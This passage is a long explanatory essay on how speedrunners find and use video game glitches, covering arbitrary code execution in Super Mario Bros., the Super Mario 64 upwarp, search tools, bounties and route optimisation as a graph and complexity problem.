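In April 2026 the games site Polygon reported that players had achieved arbitrary code execution in the original 1985 *Super Mario Bros.*, making the game run instructions of their choosing through play alone. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) and Kotaku both summarized the report. A crash in *The Lost Levels* had prompted players to look for something similar in the older game.

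The method works on the version Nintendo sold on disk in Japan. threecreepio, one of the finders, began looking in March 2025, expecting to show it was impossible, and gave up several times that year. The breakthrough came after a larger group formed on 25 December.

The route goes through the disk version's Minus World, where the game misreads some of its own program code as a list of enemies. This produces many copies of Bowser, the main villain. Each Bowser takes up two of the slots where the game stores enemies. If only one slot is free, the game writes the extra data somewhere it shouldn't.

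To fill the correct number of slots, the players needed one particular enemy to walk to the right, but it was a Goomba, which wouldn't turn around. After someone has finished the game once, Goombas become beetles, which turn to face the player when they land. The player must also be Luigi rather than Mario, because this shifts a later memory change by one byte. The height of a nearby squid then determines which instruction the processor runs.

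The trick depends partly on how the chips happen to line up when the console is switched on, so it doesn't always work. It also takes longer than playing the game normally. Its finders wanted to show that it could be done.

### The upwarp that nobody could repeat

"The upwarp" is what players call Mario's unexplained leap in the *Super Mario 64* level Tick Tock Clock. According to TheGamer's *How Ionizing Particle Outer Space Helped Super Mario 64 Speedrunner Save Time*, it happened to DOTA_Teabag in September 2013, while he was collecting red coins during a 70-star race against MidBoss.

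Players already knew that Mario could move instantly to a higher place, but only when he was rising below a ceiling he could hang from. Kill Screen notes that this time he was coming down to land, with no such ceiling above him. A repeatable version could have let players skip large parts of levels, so pannenkoek2012 offered a bounty for one.

His own tests pointed to a change in the number that stores Mario's height. According to Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021), it went from C5837800 to C4837800 in hexadecimal, a difference of one bit. The game stores height as a floating-point number, which consists of a sign, a power of two and a fraction. The bit belongs to the power of two, and flipping it takes the power from 12 to 10:

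$$-2^{12}\left(1+\tfrac{111}{4096}\right) = -4207 \quad\longrightarrow\quad -2^{10}\left(1+\tfrac{111}{4096}\right) = -1051.75.$$

The flip therefore divided Mario's height by four. Because the height was negative, this moved him up by about 3,155 units. Players can produce the same effect by changing that bit in a modified game. This is good evidence that the bit flipped in the console's memory, but it doesn't reveal what flipped it.

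Members of the TASVideos forum argued about the cause in a thread by Patashu, Personman and others. Ramzi thought an unknown series of inputs might be responsible. Others said players had already copied DOTA_Teabag's inputs without success, but Ramzi objected that the only frame-by-frame attempt he knew of had covered about 30 of 300 frames. He also doubted that anyone understood the code well enough to rule out a glitch.

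A player called nim replied that ruling out a software cause was one of the main reasons people had reconstructed the game's source code. nim added that they had spent hundreds of hours searching it for the upwarp. The game moves Mario by adding his speed to his position, so it can't lift him thousands of units in one frame unless his speed is that high or something has corrupted the memory.

nim dismissed the popular cosmic-ray theory too, and preferred a faulty console or a brief electrical disturbance while the console was reading from the cartridge. Another runner's console often produces similar glitches, apparently because of a defect. But someone bought DOTA_Teabag's console and found nothing wrong with its processor. That doesn't rule out an occasional fault elsewhere in the machine, but it means the hardware theory rests mainly on the failure to find a software cause.

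It is hard to prove that no such cause exists. Personman quoted a security researcher who had found that the game could write to the wrong part of memory if the value of its sound setting was already corrupt. Nobody has linked this to the upwarp, and the hardware explanation is still more likely. If it is correct, the code never had a loophole that searching through controller inputs could find.

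### What separates early finds from late ones?

Glitches found late usually require more conditions to be met at once. The *San Andreas* trick takes about 30 steps. According to Kotaku Australia, an infinite-lives glitch in *Super Mario Bros.*, which players found almost 30 years after the game's release, requires a two-player game, a previous victory and the first player to lose a life on purpose.

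But the number of conditions matters less than how unusual they are. MissingNo. also requires several steps in the right order, but many children playing *Pokémon* would have taken them anyway. A *Wind Waker* trick found in September 2024 mainly involves unplugging a Game Boy Advance, a handheld console that can connect to the game, twice in the last dungeon. The trick made a valuable skip much easier, but players took more than 20 years to find it because hardly anyone would have a reason to unplug the handheld there.

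Precise timing is a weaker explanation for late discovery. To reach the Minus World, a player has to jump into the wall while crouching and press left at the right moment, but players did this in the 1980s. Players found the arrow method for Barrier Skip much later, although ZeldaSpeedRuns describes it as a quick and easy way to fill the memory.

Difficult inputs delay a glitch's use in runs more than its discovery. Zombie Hovering, for example, keeps Link in the air while the player rapidly presses the B button. In June 2010, Aruki used it to skip a boss fight with a turbo controller, which presses buttons automatically. No runner did that skip on a console without a turbo controller until January 2015.

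A visible effect helps too, as it did with the Minus World and MissingNo, but somebody still has to recognize that the effect is useful. FIERCELINKMASTER mentioned Zombie Hovering in a forum post in August 2007, but nobody took notice, and Cerpin rediscovered it in June 2010. People didn't believe Girtana1's evidence for Barrier Skip. The upwarp was spectacular and caught on video, but it still hasn't given speedrunners a usable trick.

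Players would presumably find a glitch sooner if each step towards it brought some reward. The *San Andreas* trick partly supports this idea. It relies heavily on methods for running two missions at once, which runners had already developed because they saved time in ordinary runs. Without that benefit, players might never have learned enough about these methods to build the longer trick.

Human glitch hunters don't always need a reward along the way, though. Getting behind the first wall of the barrier in 2010 saved no time, but it encouraged players to keep trying for another nine years. The Minus World offered cartridge players only an endless level, but they still found it early because it was strange.

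The last difference is whether finding the glitch requires knowledge of the code. That knowledge matters most when the intermediate steps have no visible effect. The *San Andreas* trick would be almost impossible to find without it, because the casino bets look ordinary and a player could place millions of them without learning that the amounts can serve as instructions. The same is true of the squid's height in *Super Mario Bros.*

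Some late finds don't fit this pattern. Girtana1 and LinkOscuro got through the barrier in the remaster before anyone understood how. A full reconstruction of the *Super Mario 64* source code hasn't helped anyone repeat the upwarp.

Of the five features, unusual conditions and hidden intermediate steps seem to best explain why some glitches were first seen late. The other three have more effect on what happens after a sighting, such as whether anyone follows it up or manages to use the glitch in a run. Eleven hand-picked cases are too few to measure any of these effects.

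### Why can the dates mislead?

A long delay may only mean that few people were looking. The *Wind Waker* log contains no new glitches between August 2007 and March 2010, and then 19 entries for June 2010 alone, though the game hadn't changed. Part of the burst came from players building on each other's work, since at least seven of the 19 entries use Zombie Hovering or Storage, both new glitches. But the long gap before it had more to do with the players than with how hard the glitches were to find.

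Popular games get much more attention, so their glitches tend to be found sooner than equally obscure ones elsewhere. Other software may get almost no attention. Forward and colleagues suspect, for example, that very few people still look for bugs in *Lotus 1-2-3*, a spreadsheet program from the 1980s.

The earliest record of a glitch can also be much later than the first sighting. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns, players probably found the Soup Glitch in *Wind Waker* almost as soon as the game came out, but the first known mention is from 28 May 2003. In 2017 a player came across an old video of a skip that the community had missed. Late records affect easy glitches most, because players may find them before a community exists to write them down.

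Forward and colleagues point out that developers rarely patched older games, and that online distribution is changing this. If a developer fixes a fault after a month, nobody can find it in the current version ten years later, so the known glitches in frequently updated games will tend to be ones that players found quickly. A new version can also restart the search, as the three separate discoveries of AJS show.

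The biggest distortion is that undiscovered glitches don't appear in any list. Someone studying *The Wind Waker* in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the original game's barrier was secure. Players have since got past it with arrows, with bombs and, in October 2024, with an ordinary running sword slash. A game from 2023 may contain glitches that will take 20 years to find, but no list can include them yet. Press coverage has the opposite bias, toward late finds, because a new glitch in a famous 40-year-old game is news and one that players find in launch week usually isn't. The share of late finds among well-documented cases is therefore a poor guide to their share among all loopholes.

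## How do glitch hunters search, and what does each method find?

Glitch hunters use methods that range from playing a game normally to running search programs on a supercomputer. Each method finds some kinds of glitch more easily than others, and the biggest discoveries often come from combining several. For example, the 2025 discovery in *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels* came from an accident, followed by code analysis and then months of refinement.

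### From a crash to the credits

On 13 March 2025, LuigiSidekick was playing *The Lost Levels* on a Nintendo Switch when the game crashed in the final level, 8-4. Mario was falling into lava and touching a castle wall at the time, according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* (2025). LuigiSidekick, who had no connection with speedrunning, posted a clip on Twitter. On 28 March, a glitch hunter called Simplistic6502 came across the clip in a chat server for people who program the original Nintendo console, reproduced the crash in an emulator and looked for the cause.

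The fault is in how the game loads large enemies. The game has six slots for enemies and other objects, and one byte per slot shows whether that slot is free. Bowser and the long firebar, a rotating bar of flame, each need two slots. To place the second half, the game looks for the first byte that contains zero. As alexyweb and colleagues explain, the search doesn't stop after the sixth slot. If all six are full, the second half becomes a seventh object, and the game writes its data over the next zero byte in memory.

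The first time this happens, the game changes an unused byte, which has no effect. The second time, it reaches the list of numbers that identify the enemies. A green Koopa Troopa, a kind of turtle, has the number zero, so the game overwrites that number. If the firebar's first half is in the right slot, the new number is 132, which doesn't belong to any normal enemy. When the game tries to run that enemy's behaviour, the processor jumps to an area of memory that holds a timer and the state of the controllers.

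Arbitrary code execution is possible because a processor carries out whatever bytes it finds at the address it has reached, even if the programmers meant them as data. For example, a byte with the value 96 might record that the player has 96 coins. If the processor reaches that byte as an instruction, it returns to the routine it came from. A player who can send the processor to the wrong place and control the bytes there can therefore write instructions by playing. Controllers give the player a direct way to set those bytes, because the game stores each controller's eight buttons as the eight bits of one byte.

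threecreepio worked out how to get from the crash to the ending:

1. The player holds B and Select on the second controller, which produces the value 96. The processor reads this as "return" and goes back to the normal game instead of crashing.
2. Mario takes damage, which changes the timer. The new value makes the processor start reading at the first controller's byte, so the player now controls two bytes in a row.
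3. The player presses buttons on both controllers that together form an instruction to jump to an address stored elsewhere. The game uses the two bytes at that location to record the horizontal positions of Mario's fireballs.
4. The player has already placed the fireballs so that these bytes are 129 and 170. The processor combines them into the address $170 \times 256 + 129 = 43{,}649$, which is in the code for the axe at the end of the castle. That code starts the ending.

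In The Gold Split's simpler version, the seventh object directly overwrites a two-byte jump address stored just after the six slots, and the second controller stops the game from clearing those slots. The run's creators give a more exact account, in which the overflow changes an enemy's number, the fireballs supply the two-byte address, and the second controller prevents a crash.

The method needs two long firebars to load when the slots are full, with a green Koopa in the list. The final level, 8-4, is the only known place where players can arrange this. The trick saves little time because players still have to reach that level, and the whole run takes nearly eight minutes.

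The discovery depended on different people at each stage. LuigiSidekick triggered the crash but had no idea what it meant, and later asked on Twitter, "How the hell did I do that?" According to The Gold Split, most people, including its writer, would have ignored the clip because games crash all the time. Simplistic6502 knew enough about the game to see that this crash might be useful.

After that, progress was fast because many people were working on it. alexyweb submitted a complete tool-assisted run on 1 April, four days after Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash. SBDWolf and threecreepio developed another method, which uses a count of 96 coins as the "return" instruction. threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski found a setup that a human could perform, and within weeks Niftski used it to beat the previous world record by more than 12 seconds.

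*Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, February 2026) made the tool-assisted run nine frames faster. It includes a way of passing through a wall that HappyLee thought of in 2018. The trick had been useless for eight years because it reached the next pipe at exactly the same time as the existing route.

Players later used this kind of foothold to gain much more control. For the original *Super Mario Bros.*, threecreepio adapted tools first made for *The Lost Levels*. The player uses the controllers to build a tiny program in memory, one bit per frame, while the game is still running. That program stops the game, reads a new controller input on each frame and stores it as part of a larger program. In principle, a player could load a different game this way.

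Accidents like LuigiSidekick's crash in *The Lost Levels* tend to reveal glitches that start from ordinary actions and have an obvious effect. The underlying fault can be of any kind, including a memory error few people would think to look for. But the player often can't explain what happened, and Cook and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how an accidental glitch can be used. *The Lost Levels* had been out for almost 39 years before a clip of this crash reached the right person.

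### Borrowed tricks and stubborn barriers

Glitch hunters also try tricks that have worked in similar games. Cook and colleagues point out that games often share an engine or parts of their code, so they may share faults too.

*All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a 1986 promotional version made for a Japanese radio station, has a final level almost identical to the one in *The Lost Levels*. In April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues predicted that the same exploit would work there with enemy number 131 instead of 132. That December, 8BitPlumber submitted a run to TASVideos that used code execution to reach the game's ending.

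The prediction for the original *Super Mario Bros.* was less successful. The game has the same loading fault, but alexyweb and colleagues wrote that the faulty enemy could not appear in any of its levels. They were right about the enemy, but threecreepio's group later found another way to use the fault to send the processor to the wrong place. With no green Koopa in the list, the overflow continued past the enemy numbers and changed the byte that records whether Mario is walking, jumping or climbing.

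Borrowing tricks is therefore a good way to find faults in shared code, but the new game may need a different method to exploit them. Even two releases of the same game can differ. In the Super Nintendo version of *Prince of Persia*, a glitch that lets players jump between levels works properly in the American release but not in the Japanese one.

Another method is to pick an obstacle and keep trying strange things near it. The guide *Glitch Hunting* allows a vague hypothesis, such as that jumping into a wall might do something interesting. It also suggests first editing the game to put the character past the obstacle, to check that getting there would help. This method suits finding gaps in a level's boundaries and faults in collision handling, because players can keep varying their position and speed and easily see when they have got through.

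Forward and colleagues use Barrier Skip in *The Wind Waker* as an example of repeating the same actions in case something goes wrong. That describes the years of failed attempts better than the eventual success, which came when LinkOscuro got through the remaster's barrier with Item Sliding, a trick players had only recently discovered. Through those earlier attempts, players had come to understand the barrier well and could try each new trick on it.

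The first version of the skip was also disappointing. Players thought it required the Iron Boots, which take time to collect, so Kotaku estimated that it would save about five minutes instead of the hour some had imagined. A search aimed at one barrier can succeed without immediately making runs much faster.

### Saved states and source code

Stepping through a game frame by frame in an emulator is better for finding faults that last only an instant. Cook and colleagues argue that people who make tool-assisted runs notice small details that normal play would hide. Repeating the same moment with one input changed is particularly useful for finding time-and-state glitches.

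The level-skipping glitch in the Super Nintendo *Prince of Persia* depends on pausing and quitting at one exact frame. *Submission #10765* (Challenger, 2026) explains that when the player chooses "Game End" from the pause menu, the game runs for one more frame before it quits. If the player does this on the last frame before entering a new room, the game loads that room during the extra frame, after it has begun shutting down. Pieces of rubble then appear as a cloud of garbled graphics because the game reads their data from outdated locations. If the prince touches the cloud during that frame, the game overwrites a value in memory, such as the current level number or his health.

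A player called mintlody posted a short tool-assisted run with the glitch in 2014. MESHUGGAH tried to replicate it in 2018, but the third attempt to corrupt the game failed. Players later discovered that they could jump from level 1 to level 8 in the American version. Challenger's run skips 15 of the game's 20 levels in the first minute. It took a lot of testing to find which jumps would leave the game playable.

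Reading the code can show a player why the game behaves as it did in tests with saved states. Players first turn the program back into readable instructions, either in the processor's language (disassembly) or in a higher-level one such as C (decompilation). Reading the code is the best way to find memory faults whose intermediate steps have no visible effect.

The search for code execution in the original *Super Mario Bros.* relied on this. From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the game would allow in the disk version's Minus World. The level is underwater, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and they don't turn around when they collide, so there were few ways to move them into place. After the larger group formed in December, its members found they could send the processor to the memory addresses that control the console's graphics chip. threecreepio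 thought this was probably useless because the chip behaves inconsistently.

OnehundredthCoin happened to be an expert on that chip and, while developing an emulator, had written detailed tests of how it responds when the processor reads from it. Those tests helped explain why the height of a squid on the screen would determine the processor's next instruction. To find a useful instruction, OnehundredthCoin then ran a loop that tried all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed memory in potentially useful ways.

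threecreepio then compared each change with the disassembled code. Most did nothing helpful, and one promising option led to a dead end. Then Simplistic6502 suggested playing as Luigi, and one of the changes this made available altered the code that handles power-ups, such as mushrooms. About 15 minutes after testing it, the group had full control.

The tiny loop was useful only because the group understood the code well enough to know where to run it, which reduced an enormous search to 256 cases. But reading code can also make experts too confident that something is impossible. After the larger group formed, its members spent sessions going over the ways the exploit came close but couldn't work, and Simplistic6502 was convinced for a while that there was no hope.

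### How much do players use brute force?

Brute force means having a computer try large numbers of inputs. Even a short sequence can be too long to search completely. With one button, which the player either presses or doesn't on each frame, 30 frames allow

$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

different sequences. That is half a second of play. A contributor to the TASVideos thread *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* argued that such calculations are too pessimistic because most of these sequences are absurd. If Mario needs to run right, the program can hold the button down instead of testing every way of tapping it.

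Restrictions like this have made some very large searches possible. In *Submission #7116*, eien86 describes Jaffar, a program that searched the DOS version of *Prince of Persia* on a supercomputer. It uses breadth-first search, which examines everything the player could do on one frame before moving to the next. eien86 kept the search manageable by limiting it to a route that players had already chosen. Jaffar found the fastest way to follow that route, but it couldn't discover shortcuts elsewhere.

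*Super Mario 64* has several tools of its own. FramePerfection's *Super Mario 64 bruteforcers* are programs that use the game's decompiled code to simulate short sections without running the whole game. They make small changes to a sequence of inputs, score the result and repeat. branpk's *Wafel* lets scripts control the game, read and change its memory, and jump back to an earlier frame. Scattershot optimizes runs automatically, and a TASVideos forum member wrote that it had thoroughly beaten human authors in the level Whomp's Fortress.

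These tools help check a claim by Forward and colleagues (2024) that glitch hunters don't typically use fuzzing or symbolic execution, two standard techniques for finding software bugs. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see if anything breaks. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and works out what values would make the program follow a particular path.

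Like fuzzers, FramePerfection's programs alter inputs and run the code many times, but they search for a better score on a set goal rather than for unexpected behaviour. FramePerfection states that the aim is to improve existing tool-assisted runs. Jaffar has a similar purpose, and neither uses anything like symbolic execution.

In two cases closer to discovery, people and programs shared the work. An author on TASVideos used a bot to help make a run of the Nintendo Entertainment System version of *Prince of Persia*, and the run introduced precise inputs that trigger the end of a level. OnehundredthCoin's loop also resembled fuzzing, since it forced unusual values into the processor to see what would happen.

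Forward and colleagues therefore seem right that players rarely use these techniques to find new glitches, but players do automate searches. For example, eien86 used breadth-first search, a standard AI method, on every level of a game. Cook and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that people make tool-assisted runs manually, without AI search.

Scripted search works best when the goal is precise, such as reaching a door one frame sooner, and the program can measure progress toward it. It can find timing and movement tricks that people miss because it tries combinations that would bore or exhaust them. It works much less well when nobody knows what a useful result would look like. For example, a program that scores attempts by Mario's distance from a door won't save an attempt just because it caused a strange crash.

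### What do bounties pay for?

A cash bounty can attract more people and direct them to a particular problem, though it doesn't tell them how to search. The $1,000 bounty for the *Super Mario 64* upwarp was for recreating one specific event, which, according to Guinness World Records, nobody had reported in the game's previous 19 years.

Other bounties leave the method and even the type of glitch open. In *$300 glitch hunting bounty*, qwertyquerty offered to pay for any new technique that saved at least 60 seconds in an Any% run of *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess*. The bounty was split equally between two versions of the game, so a technique that worked in both could earn the full amount.

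The conditions for payment affect what people look for. A 60-second minimum encourages players to hunt for major skips and doesn't reward them for finding an odd effect that might become useful later. LuigiSidekick's crash clip would not have met the *Twilight Princess* standard, because it saved no time at that point. The Barrier Skip bounty rose in value if players could use the skip in a real-time run, and the carpetless bounty went to the first full-game record with that trick. These two offers reward turning a glitch into a usable technique at least as much as finding it first.

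### What do re-record counts measure?

The number of times an author loads a saved state gives a rough idea of the effort behind a tool-assisted run. Challenger's *Prince of Persia* run has a count of 62,095. If each load took ten seconds, including the play that followed, that would be about 170 hours of work. But the count measures refinement better than discovery, as a comparison of five runs suggests:

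| Run | Re-records | What the run added |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lost Levels*, April 2025 | 6 | First complete run with code execution |
| *All Night Nippon*, December 2025 | 11,672 | The same kind of ending in a related game |
| *The Lost Levels*, February 2026 | 70,432 | A nine-frame improvement |
| *Prince of Persia* (Super Nintendo), October 2026 | 62,095 | A run built on a glitch known since 2014 |
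| *Prince of Persia* (DOS), with Jaffar | 836,877,925,474 | The fastest movement along a fixed route |

The first *Lost Levels* run introduced the biggest new idea but has by far the smallest count, at six loads. Its authors couldn't have developed the idea with so few, so they must have done most of their experiments outside the file they submitted. The count also omits LuigiSidekick's playthrough, Simplistic6502's analysis of the crash and the discussions that followed.

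The improved version has more than 11,000 times as many re-records and is 0.15 seconds faster. The re-record count is hard to interpret, though, because HappyLee and colleagues reused much of a run from 2017, and some of the re-records may date from then. The count also excludes time spent reading, and HappyLee spent more time learning how code execution works than on anything else.

Challenger's count has the same limitation. It includes work on the final run but may not include mintlody's tests in 2014 or the research that began in 2018. A player could load a state thousands of times to save a few frames with a known glitch, while someone else could find a new glitch by reading the code, without loading a state.

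Programs make rerecord counts even harder to compare. A contributor to *Rerecord count definition* explained that the count should exclude loads made by scripts, but that some runs include them by mistake. The DOS figure eien86 reported uses a strict definition that includes the program's work. That figure is about 870 times the total for the entire TASVideos archive, as implied by the site's average, so the archive's statistics evidently leave it out. Low counts can be unreliable too. In *Movie statistics and rerecords*, a forum member doubted that anyone had made a 30-minute run with only six rerecords.

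## How does the choice of route decide which glitches matter?

Players can make one part of a run faster by loading a saved state thousands of times, but this doesn't tell them whether to include that part at all. They decide that through routing, which means choosing which tasks and glitches to use and in what order. Cook and colleagues give two examples of how routing varies. In the *Dark Souls* category that requires players to beat every boss, routing only means finding the fastest order. In *Final Fantasy XII*, players need a certain amount of money, which they can get by fighting monsters, doing quests or selling items, so they also have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

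Some glitches save no time until players change another part of the route, so players can know about a glitch for years before they have a use for it.

### Routing as a graph problem

Groß and colleagues describe routing as a search for the shortest path through a graph, which is a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is an event, such as collecting an item or beating a boss. Each arrow is a way of getting from one event to another, with a weight equal to the time it takes. They write this as

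$$G = (V, E, w), \qquad w : E \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $V$ is the set of events, $E$ is the set of arrows and $w$ gives each arrow its time. The player has to get from the starting event $v_\alpha$ to the ending event $v_\omega$ as fast as possible, passing through every event in $V_r$, the set that the category requires.

A graph limited to the events in $V_r$ can leave out the best route, because a detour can save time later in the run. Groß and colleagues give an example from *Ocarina of Time*. Many of its categories don't require bombchus, which are explosives that move along the ground, but many runs begin with a trip to collect some because glitches that use explosives make later journeys much faster.

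The bombchus cause a second problem, because the same journey takes less time when Link is carrying them. Standard methods for finding shortest paths, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, need each arrow to have a fixed weight. One solution is to replace events with complete game states, which include Link's location, items and the time of day. Being at a temple with bombchus and being there without them are then different points, so each arrow's weight stays fixed. But the graph becomes enormous, and probably infinite, since players can repeat some events as often as they like.

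Groß and colleagues also suggest giving each arrow more than one number. A difficulty rating would let a program choose routes to suit a player's skill. A "hidden gain" score would estimate how much an event helps later. This takes less work than tracking every game state but is less accurate.

Groß and colleagues only propose this approach and didn't build a routing program. They suggest methods that might work, such as evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a set of routes and keep the better ones. Someone would also have to find and time the journeys between events by hand.

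They do describe two working programs by other people. Iškovs wrote one for *Morrowind*, a large role-playing game, to plan a run in which the player becomes leader of every faction. The only person on that category's leaderboard at the time had learned the route from Iškovs's work. A player called JaV used the other to choose the order of checkpoints in the racing game *TrackMania Nations Forever*. JaV had to remove implausible connections and test the results by driving them, but the work led to faster times on the leaderboard.

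### A glitch that costs ten seconds

Suppose a game has three segments, which normally take 60, 90 and 200 seconds. A glitch in segment 1 adds 10 seconds to that segment but leaves a door open in segment 3. Going through the door skips 120 seconds of play.

| Route | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 60 | 90 | 200 | 350 |
| Glitch without the skip | 70 | 90 | 200 | 360 |
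| Glitch and skip | 70 | 90 | 80 | 240 |

A player who starts with normal play and improves one segment at a time will never reach the third route:

1. In segment 1, the player compares 60 seconds with 70 and rejects the glitch.
2. Segment 2 has no alternative, so it stays the same.
3. In segment 3, the door is closed because the player didn't do the glitch, so the skip is impossible.

The player stops at 350 seconds, even when timing the whole run after each change, because adding the glitch alone raises the total to 360.

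A search over whole routes compares all three totals and picks 240. It can also work backwards using game states, as Groß and colleagues' second graph would allow. Let $T_i(g)$ be the shortest time from the start of segment $i$ to the end of the game, where $g$ is 1 if the player has done the glitch and 0 otherwise. Then

$$T_3(0) = 200, \quad T_3(1) = 80, \quad T_2(0) = 290, \quad T_2(1) = 170,$$

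$$T_1(0) = \min(60 + 290,\; 70 + 170) = 240.$$

The glitch is now the better choice in segment 1, because the comparison includes how long the rest of the game takes after each choice. Changing segments 1 and 3 together would also find the faster route, but the chance of hitting on the right combination falls as the number of steps grows. Searching routes won't help if nobody knows the skip exists.

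Language-model agents can get stuck in a similar way. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) found that agents given a slow starting route mostly stayed close to it when they could test only one version per turn.

*Super Mario 64 DS in 8:58.41*, by ALAKTORN and MKDasher, describes a tool-assisted run of the handheld remake of *Super Mario 64* that collects three stars. The previous run collected only one, and collecting more had seemed an obvious waste of time. But three stars open a room where a rabbit stands near a wall. If Mario stands between them and talks to the rabbit, the game pushes him through the wall. He can then walk around outside the map, get behind a locked door and skip an entire Bowser level. The new run was 52.24 seconds faster, mostly because of the route.

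The pair evaluated the whole route before they could perform it. In 2012 MKDasher couldn't get the rabbit close enough to the wall, so he used a cheat to put Mario on the other side and played on from there. The test suggested that the route would save about 40 seconds. They still gave up, but ALAKTORN tried again in 2014 and found that jumping behind the rabbit worked from slightly further away.

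### How hard is it to find the best route?

Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* that deciding whether a player can finish the game at all is NP-hard for generalized versions of Mario, Zelda and three other series. For any known method that solves every case, the time needed grows explosively as the levels get larger. Lafond (2018), in *The complexity of speedrunning video games*, assumes that players already know one way to finish and asks whether they can find a faster one.

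His main example is the *Mega Man* series, in which players choose the order of the stages and gain a new weapon from each. In *Mega Man 2*, the boss Crash Man takes 2 points of damage from the ordinary weapon but 20 from the one gained by beating Air Man, so it helps to beat Air Man first. If a player has several useful tools for the same obstacle, only the best one counts. In *Mega Man 3*, one weapon saves about 8 seconds against a giant snake and a flying device saves about 15 by letting the player pass over it, so a player with both saves about 15 seconds rather than 23.

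Lafond treats each stage $S_i$ as a set of events on which the player might save time. If $e(S_j)$ is the time that the weapon from stage $S_j$ saves on event $e$, the aim is to find the order $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \sum_{e \in S_i} \max_{S_j <_\pi S_i} e(S_j),$$

where $S_j <_\pi S_i$ means that the player completes $S_j$ before $S_i$.

The problem is easy if each stage contains only one event, such as its boss fight, but NP-hard if stages can contain several. One difficulty is that useful weapons can form a loop. If stage A's weapon helps in B, B's helps in C and C's helps in A, no stage order gets all three savings.

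Finding a route that saves at least half as much time as the best one is much easier. Lafond shows that a player can take any order and its reverse, then keep the better one. For every event, the stage with the best weapon comes before it in one of the two orders. Every possible saving therefore appears in at least one order, so the better order gets at least half of the total.

Getting close to perfect is harder. Lafond considers a player who is willing to lose at most $k$ seconds compared with getting the best saving on every event. He proves that this problem is "W[2]-hard" in $k$, which is strong evidence that even a small $k$ doesn't make the search manageable. His proof uses a game with one very long stage, where each obstacle needs a weapon from one of several other stages. Visiting any of those stages early costs one second, so the player wants the fewest early visits that provide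 a weapon for every obstacle. This is a larger version of the ten-second glitch problem, with many small losses to choose from and a large saving that depends on which ones the player combines.

Lafond also studies damage boosting, in which players get hurt on purpose to save time. In *Castlevania*, a bat can knock the hero over a wall, which saves 30 to 40 seconds. But health is limited, so a player may have to skip one boost to have enough health for a better one later. Players can also take a detour to collect food that restores health, which is worthwhile only if the extra boosts save more time than the detour takes.

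These results describe how the difficulty grows with a game's size, so a particular game may still be small enough to solve completely. Eight stages have only 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check almost instantly, but twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. For most games the bigger obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of the glitches. Groß and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a final, unbeatable route for *Ocarina of Time*, partly because players are still finding new glitches.

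### How one glitch changes the value of another

A new glitch can also make later parts of a run slower. In the shooter *BioShock*, players found a skip that left them without a certain skill. According to Cook and colleagues, the skip saved time overall, but players had to find a new approach to later levels where they would have used the skill. A player would have overestimated the saving by timing only the skipped section, or underestimated it by following the old route after the skip.

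The value of a glitch therefore depends on which other techniques players know. If $T^*(A)$ is the time of the fastest route using techniques from a set $A$, then the value of adding glitch $g$ is

$$T^*(A) - T^*(A \cup \{g\}).$$

In the three-segment example, the glitch saves 110 seconds for a player who knows about the skip, but no time for a player who doesn't, because that player's best route leaves the glitch out.

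A later discovery can also make a glitch unnecessary. In October 2016, players of *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess HD* began using a difficult series of tricks to get bombs, which they needed for a fight on a bridge, without entering a dungeon called Goron Mines. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History*, this saved about nine minutes. In August 2018, MrMrMen found a way to skip the fight. The old tricks still worked, but players no longer needed them, so they dropped the whole series and saved another seven and a half minutes.

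### Glitches that players knew before they were useful

The same game has a well-documented glitch that no route used for four years. On 3 March 2016, the day before the official release, TreZc0_ found that Link could ride his horse through a closed gate and leave his home village early. Leaving early didn't help in the main Any% route, because Link had to stay for a second day to get a fishing rod. He needed the rod to catch a fish whose scent would guide him up a snowy mountain.

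On 26 April 2020, Ekke325 found a precise jump that let Link climb the mountain without the scent. Link no longer needed the fishing rod, so players could skip the second day. Within two days, they were using a new route that combined the jump, the gate glitch and an even older trick for completing a rescue without a weapon. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns, the three together save about nine minutes. Gymnast86 also found a new setup for the gate glitch that week, so the glitch may have become easier to perform as well as more useful.

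Another trick from *Twilight Princess HD* is closer to the worked example because it really is slower where players perform it. In July 2016, Draconif found how to reach the upper floor of a dungeon with the clawshot, a kind of grappling hook. Players already had a faster method using bombs. The mountain jump let them finish the All Dungeons category without bombs, but runners kept collecting them because they assumed this was quicker. In late 2021, EmberMTZ timed both options and found that using the clawshot and skipping the bombs saved about 50 seconds. Players had known both parts of the faster route for more than a year without comparing the total times.

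The rules of a category can also make an old glitch valuable. In 2009, *Ocarina of Time* players discovered how to make the game load duplicate copies of a room. In 2017, Dannyb posted a video in which repeated duplication made floors and walls stop working and then crashed the game. *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina of Time Speedrun* (Scott, 2024) reports that nobody could explain these effects until January 2024. Too many solid objects had overflowed their allotted memory, and players could use the overflow to create an exit leading straight to the end of the game.

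By then the Any% record was under four minutes, so the new exit was no use there. But it was very useful in a popular category that bans the memory trick behind that record, where the best time fell from 12 minutes 57 seconds to under 11 minutes by February. Most of the delay came from the difficulty of understanding the crash, whereas the horse glitch was delayed because it needed another glitch.

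Players therefore have good reason to record glitches that don't save time. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, a player called Mugg lists a *Super Mario Land* glitch that became useful only in a later run, where it saved about a second. Mugg also lists a way to corrupt the memory of a *Dragon Ball Z* game, with the note "Not useful yet".

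## Why do some loopholes cost so much more search than others?

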